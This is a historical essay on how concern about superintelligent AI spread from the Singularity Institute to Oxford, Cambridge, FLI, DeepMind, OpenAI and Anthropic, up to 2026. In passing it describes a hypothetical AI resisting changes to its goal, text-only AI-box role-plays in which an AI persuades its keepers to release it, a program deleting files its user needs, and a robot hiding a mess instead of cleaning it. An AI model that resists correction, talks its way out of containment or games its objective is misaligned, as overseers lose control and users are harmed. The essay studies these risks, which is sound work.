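In 2000 the Singularity Institute was probably the only organisation that paid anyone to think about the danger of superintelligent machines. By 2015, Oxford and Cambridge had research centres that studied it, the standard textbook on AI covered it, and the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took it seriously. The institute supplied some of the ideas and introduced several of the people involved to each other. Much of the rest came from Nick Bostrom, who had started out on the same mailing lists, and from AI researchers who had developed their ideas independently of the institute.

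### Bostrom and the paperclips

The best-known example in the subject comes from a six-page conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal, and would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to show what could happen if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing a machine's goals.

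He drew on the institute's work. He cited *Creating Friendly AI* when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He also cited Yudkowsky's role-plays as "preliminary experimental evidence" that an AI that could communicate only by text could persuade its keepers to release it. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists only two such games before 2003. The person guarding the AI gave in both times, but two games are too few to count as an experiment.

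Ideas may have travelled in the other direction too. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. A year later, Yudkowsky based coherent extrapolated volition on a similar idea.

Bostrom also argued, as Yudkowsky had, that a machine with a friendly top goal would have no reason to change it. But the paperclip machine would have no reason to change its goal either, so it would be almost impossible to correct. For this reason, Yudkowsky had wanted an AI to treat its goal as a rough approximation when he wrote about the problem in 2001. Bostrom instead recommended giving it a definite goal and getting that goal right.

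In the paper that gave the most famous example of the danger from AI, Bostrom ended by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", so that it could remove the danger from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in January 2000, with a weaker warning, but he says he had given up hurrying by the end of 2002.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

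In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at first for three years. One of his three researchers was Anders Sandberg, who had also belonged to the Extropians, so FHI had much the same transhumanist roots as the Singularity Institute.

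AI was a minor subject at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for several years. Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he admits is biased. He recalls that the early work was mostly EU-funded research on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI's researchers also studied why nobody has seen signs of aliens, how to copy a brain into a computer, and whether insurers were all relying on the same faulty models. They later began studying engineered pandemics.

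Their work on particle accelerators is a good example of how they approached a danger that nobody could measure. Physicists had calculated that an accelerator was extremely unlikely to create something that would destroy the planet. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when the calculated risk is tiny, a mistake in the calculation may be the larger danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious error, and if it does, the real risk is one in a thousand. The total is then

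0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Karnofsky's doubts about a Friendly AI that 100 experts had checked followed similar lines.

FHI published far more than the Singularity Institute did. Between November 2005 and July 2007 its small staff produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Oxford researchers needed papers to win grants and satisfy appointment panels, while Yudkowsky's job did not depend on them, so he could write for a blog instead. The difference in output was not due to money. One outsider's figures suggest that FHI spent about $711,000 in the year to September 2009, about a third more than the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009.

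A donor choosing between the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) compared their concrete outputs in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. FHI had published a report of its achievements, but the donor had to gather most of the Singularity Institute's from its blog. Such a count favours FHI because it includes papers that don't make AI any safer, such as one on drugs that improve memory, but gives no credit for a blog that attracts researchers. Sandberg concedes that FHI did some less relevant work just to pay the bills. Still, publishing the argument about AI in journals made it much easier for academics to cite or criticise.

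### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. At FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, participants received an early manuscript of the book and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gave a talk. FHI then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. The book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014.

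Two of its main claims were already familiar to the Singularity Institute. The "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Yudkowsky had denied this in 1997 but accepted it by about 2002. "Instrumental convergence" is Bostrom's name for the tendency that Omohundro had described as AI drives.

Bostrom examined the obvious fixes more systematically than his predecessors had. Burden and colleagues describe his example of a machine designed to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If it is 99.99 per cent sure, another count might make it 99.999 per cent sure, and its goal gives it no reason to stop checking. It could end up converting the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

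The two institutes' contributions are hard to separate because their people worked together. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes and wrote a chapter for the accompanying book. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote with Bostrom for a Cambridge handbook, covered both the harm machines might do and the moral status they might have. Many of the ideas in *Superintelligence* came from Yudkowsky and Omohundro, while Bostrom contributed definitions, patient treatment of objections and an Oxford affiliation.

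The book reached more prominent readers than any Singularity Institute publication had. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's use, in *Superintelligence*, of a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050. Etzioni asked 80 fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. None said within ten years, 7.5 per cent said in ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said later than that, and 25 per cent said never. He concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and Allan Dafoe replied that the book's case did not depend on an early date. They were right on this point. An expert who expects superintelligence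 in 40 years may still think it dangerous, and Etzioni had not asked whether it was.

FHI grew to about 40 people, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million. Much of the money went unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty limited FHI's hiring, then froze it from 2020. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy, and says that getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails. Ough also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, who thought that being uncooperative had done FHI serious harm. Oxford had given the subject respectability, but FHI depended on the university's continued support. MIRI, which was never part of a university, continued after FHI closed.

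### A taxi in Copenhagen

The Cambridge centre owes more to the Singularity Institute, though indirectly. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Huw Price (2013) describes sharing a taxi in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to become a professor of philosophy at Cambridge. According to CSER (2021), the two men met the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most accounts date the centre to 2012, though the *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to July 2013.

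Jaan Tallinn was already convinced that AI posed a serious risk before he shared a taxi with Huw Price. Notes published by Open Philanthropy record that he was a donor to the Singularity Institute by February 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute also helped, as its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Martin Rees brought the centre a standing that neither institute could have given it. His own worries about extinction mostly concerned dangers from biology and physics, which the centre studied alongside AI.

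### What AI researchers did by themselves

Some academics had studied how software could cause harm before the Singularity Institute existed. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics*, whose title comes from Asimov. The paper dealt with "softbots", programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer network. A softbot told to free disk space might delete files its user needs.

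Weld and Etzioni let the user set two kinds of limit. The program must never disturb some conditions, such as there being at least one copy of every file. It may change others temporarily but must restore them before finishing. For instance, it could unpack a compressed file to search it, but would have to compress it again afterward. The planning program rejects or repairs any plan that breaks these limits. This works when people can list what matters and the program can predict the effects of its actions. Yudkowsky's objection to fixed rules was about a machine that could rewrite them, which a softbot could not do.

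Their paper is good evidence that AI researchers would have studied safety without Yudkowsky. It is weaker evidence that they would have studied superintelligence, because Etzioni dismissed that danger 22 years later.

The AI profession first examined the concern officially in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Enthusiasts for the singularity had probably helped to prompt this. The panel's members, all established researchers, met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Horvitz said in an interview that popular ideas about the singularity reminded him of the Rapture, a comparison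 Rees had also made.

The institute had a clearer success that December, when the third edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* became the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig reported his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while allowing for mistakes in their own designs and for changes as the machine learns. Including his view did not mean they endorsed all of it, but students now met the problem in their AI textbook. Russell later made the problem the centre of his own research.

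### The Future of Life Institute and Puerto Rico

Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014, with Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Tegmark later said that four of the five founders had attended workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, which had begun as part of the Singularity Institute, and that the center had been instrumental in creating FLI. The rationality teaching that Karnofsky had considered a distraction therefore spread concern about AI risk, mainly by bringing suitable people together.

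From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for researchers from universities and companies. In an open letter that followed, signatories including Russell, Norvig, Musk and Stephen Hawking called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Nate Soares of MIRI called the conference the turning point when leading academics began to pay attention.

People could sign the letter without believing in an intelligence explosion, and it covered reliable software and the effects of AI on jobs as well as superintelligence. The signatures therefore show that many AI researchers accepted safety as a proper subject, but not that they shared Yudkowsky's fears. A longer list of research priorities accompanied the letter and cited several of MIRI's papers.

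Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and FLI awarded about $7 million in its first round of grants. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million. MIRI, which had worked on the problem longest, received about $250,000, less than 4 per cent of the total. Most of the money went to people with university posts, who could study related questions in existing AI systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others published in June 2016, did the most to make this kind of work familiar. Its example was a cleaning robot. One problem was how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase when nobody had told it that vases matter, which is close to what Weld and Etzioni had asked about files. Another was how to stop it from covering up a mess instead of removing it. Researchers could test solutions to these problems on existing machines, whereas almost nobody could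 build the ideal agents in MIRI's theorems.

### DeepMind

The institute's links with AI companies go back to Shane Legg. Around 2000 he worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and he later received a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general intelligence.

Legg worked on building advanced AI even though he thought it was dangerous. In 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

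DeepMind found its first important investor through the Singularity Summit. According to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Hassabis and Legg were looking for someone rich and eccentric enough to fund a company with no product. They spoke at the 2010 Summit partly to meet Peter Thiel, and got into a party at his house. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and Thiel was a strong player, so Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of asking for money. Thiel invested, and Tallinn later did too.

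The institute gave DeepMind's founders access to perhaps the only group of investors who already took building general intelligence seriously. It did not give them that aim, which they had chosen before they met Thiel. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for AI. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, people believe that Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Tallinn influenced this decision. The promise was a modest safeguard, and outsiders learned almost nothing about what the board did.

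### OpenAI

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who had also invested in the company and did not trust Google with it. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thanked Karnofsky, Amodei and Muehlhauser, who was still MIRI's executive director, for reading drafts of his posts on the subject.

In an email that May, made public in a later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with Thiel among its backers.

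Altman's reasoning had the same form as the institute's own plan up to about 2013. Both he and the institute thought that somebody would build advanced AI, that most of the people who might do so were not careful enough, and that careful people should therefore get there first. Yudkowsky later said that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, because it set rival groups racing when there had been some hope of cooperation.

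Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, eight times its grant to MIRI that year, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei worked at OpenAI, then left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round.

### Did the warnings start the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman seems to have enjoyed teasing a critic, so his ranking deserves little weight. But he was in a position to know why he had founded OpenAI, and the record of the Summit supports his claim about DeepMind.

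Safety research also helped the companies. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, and Christiano, who had worked on the Singularity Institute's theorem about truth, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, a neural network learns to predict which they will prefer, and programmers train the AI to give answers with high predicted scores. The researchers wanted a way to teach a machine aims that nobody can write down. OpenAI used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a commercial race.

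There is also good evidence against the charge. The breakthrough that made this race possible came in 2012, when a group in Toronto showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. The group had no connection with the institute, and Yudkowsky had not expected much from neural networks. Google had started its own research group on neural networks in 2011, and its researchers later invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Companies could see for themselves that the technology would make money.

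The warnings therefore probably affected who joined the race more than whether it happened. Without them, DeepMind might have struggled to raise money in 2010, and OpenAI might never have existed in a similar form. Google and others would still have had the neural networks, the chips and a reason to use them. ChatGPT or something like it might have appeared a few years later, though this is a guess, and a delay of several decades seems implausible.

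FHI's researchers saw why even careful competitors could raise the risk of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest score wins, where a team's score is its ability minus its safety level. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level.

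Suppose team A has an ability of 1.5 and team B 1.2, and each cares only about winning. If both choose full safety, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety to 0.6, and A then has to cut its own. This continues until B has almost no safety left and scores nearly 1.2. To be sure of staying ahead, A has to cut its safety to about 0.3, the size of its lead in ability, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the teams care less about losing, or if fewer of them compete, the danger usually falls. By this reasoning, founding OpenAI as a safer rival to Google could have increased the risk even if its founders were sincere.

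A defender of the warnings can argue that they also drew more people into safety research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the warnings powerful AI would have arrived after 30 years, with ten people working on its safety, for a total of 300 person-years of work. If the warnings brought AI forward by five years but raised the average number of researchers to 200, the total would be 25 × 200 = 5,000 person-years. That would be a large improvement if more people can make up for less time. They may be able to when the task is testing many AI systems, but they cannot do much to speed up a treaty or to study a machine that nobody has built yet.

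### Institutions by late 2026

The AI companies that grew out of this history now have written rules on catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. Under these frameworks, the companies list dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, test each new model for them, and say what precautions they will take if they find them. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

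Governments became involved at about the same time. In November 2023, 28 countries met at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war, and signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test the most advanced models. Both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names by the middle of 2025, but they continued testing.

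Calls to slow AI development have increasingly come from leaders within the industry. FLI's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two heads of smaller AI companies signed it, as did Musk, who founded another AI company that same year. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, but two months later all three signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he asked for coordination within the industry and between countries. Altman said he agreed with the essay. In the FHI model, a team that slows down alone loses to a rival that does not.
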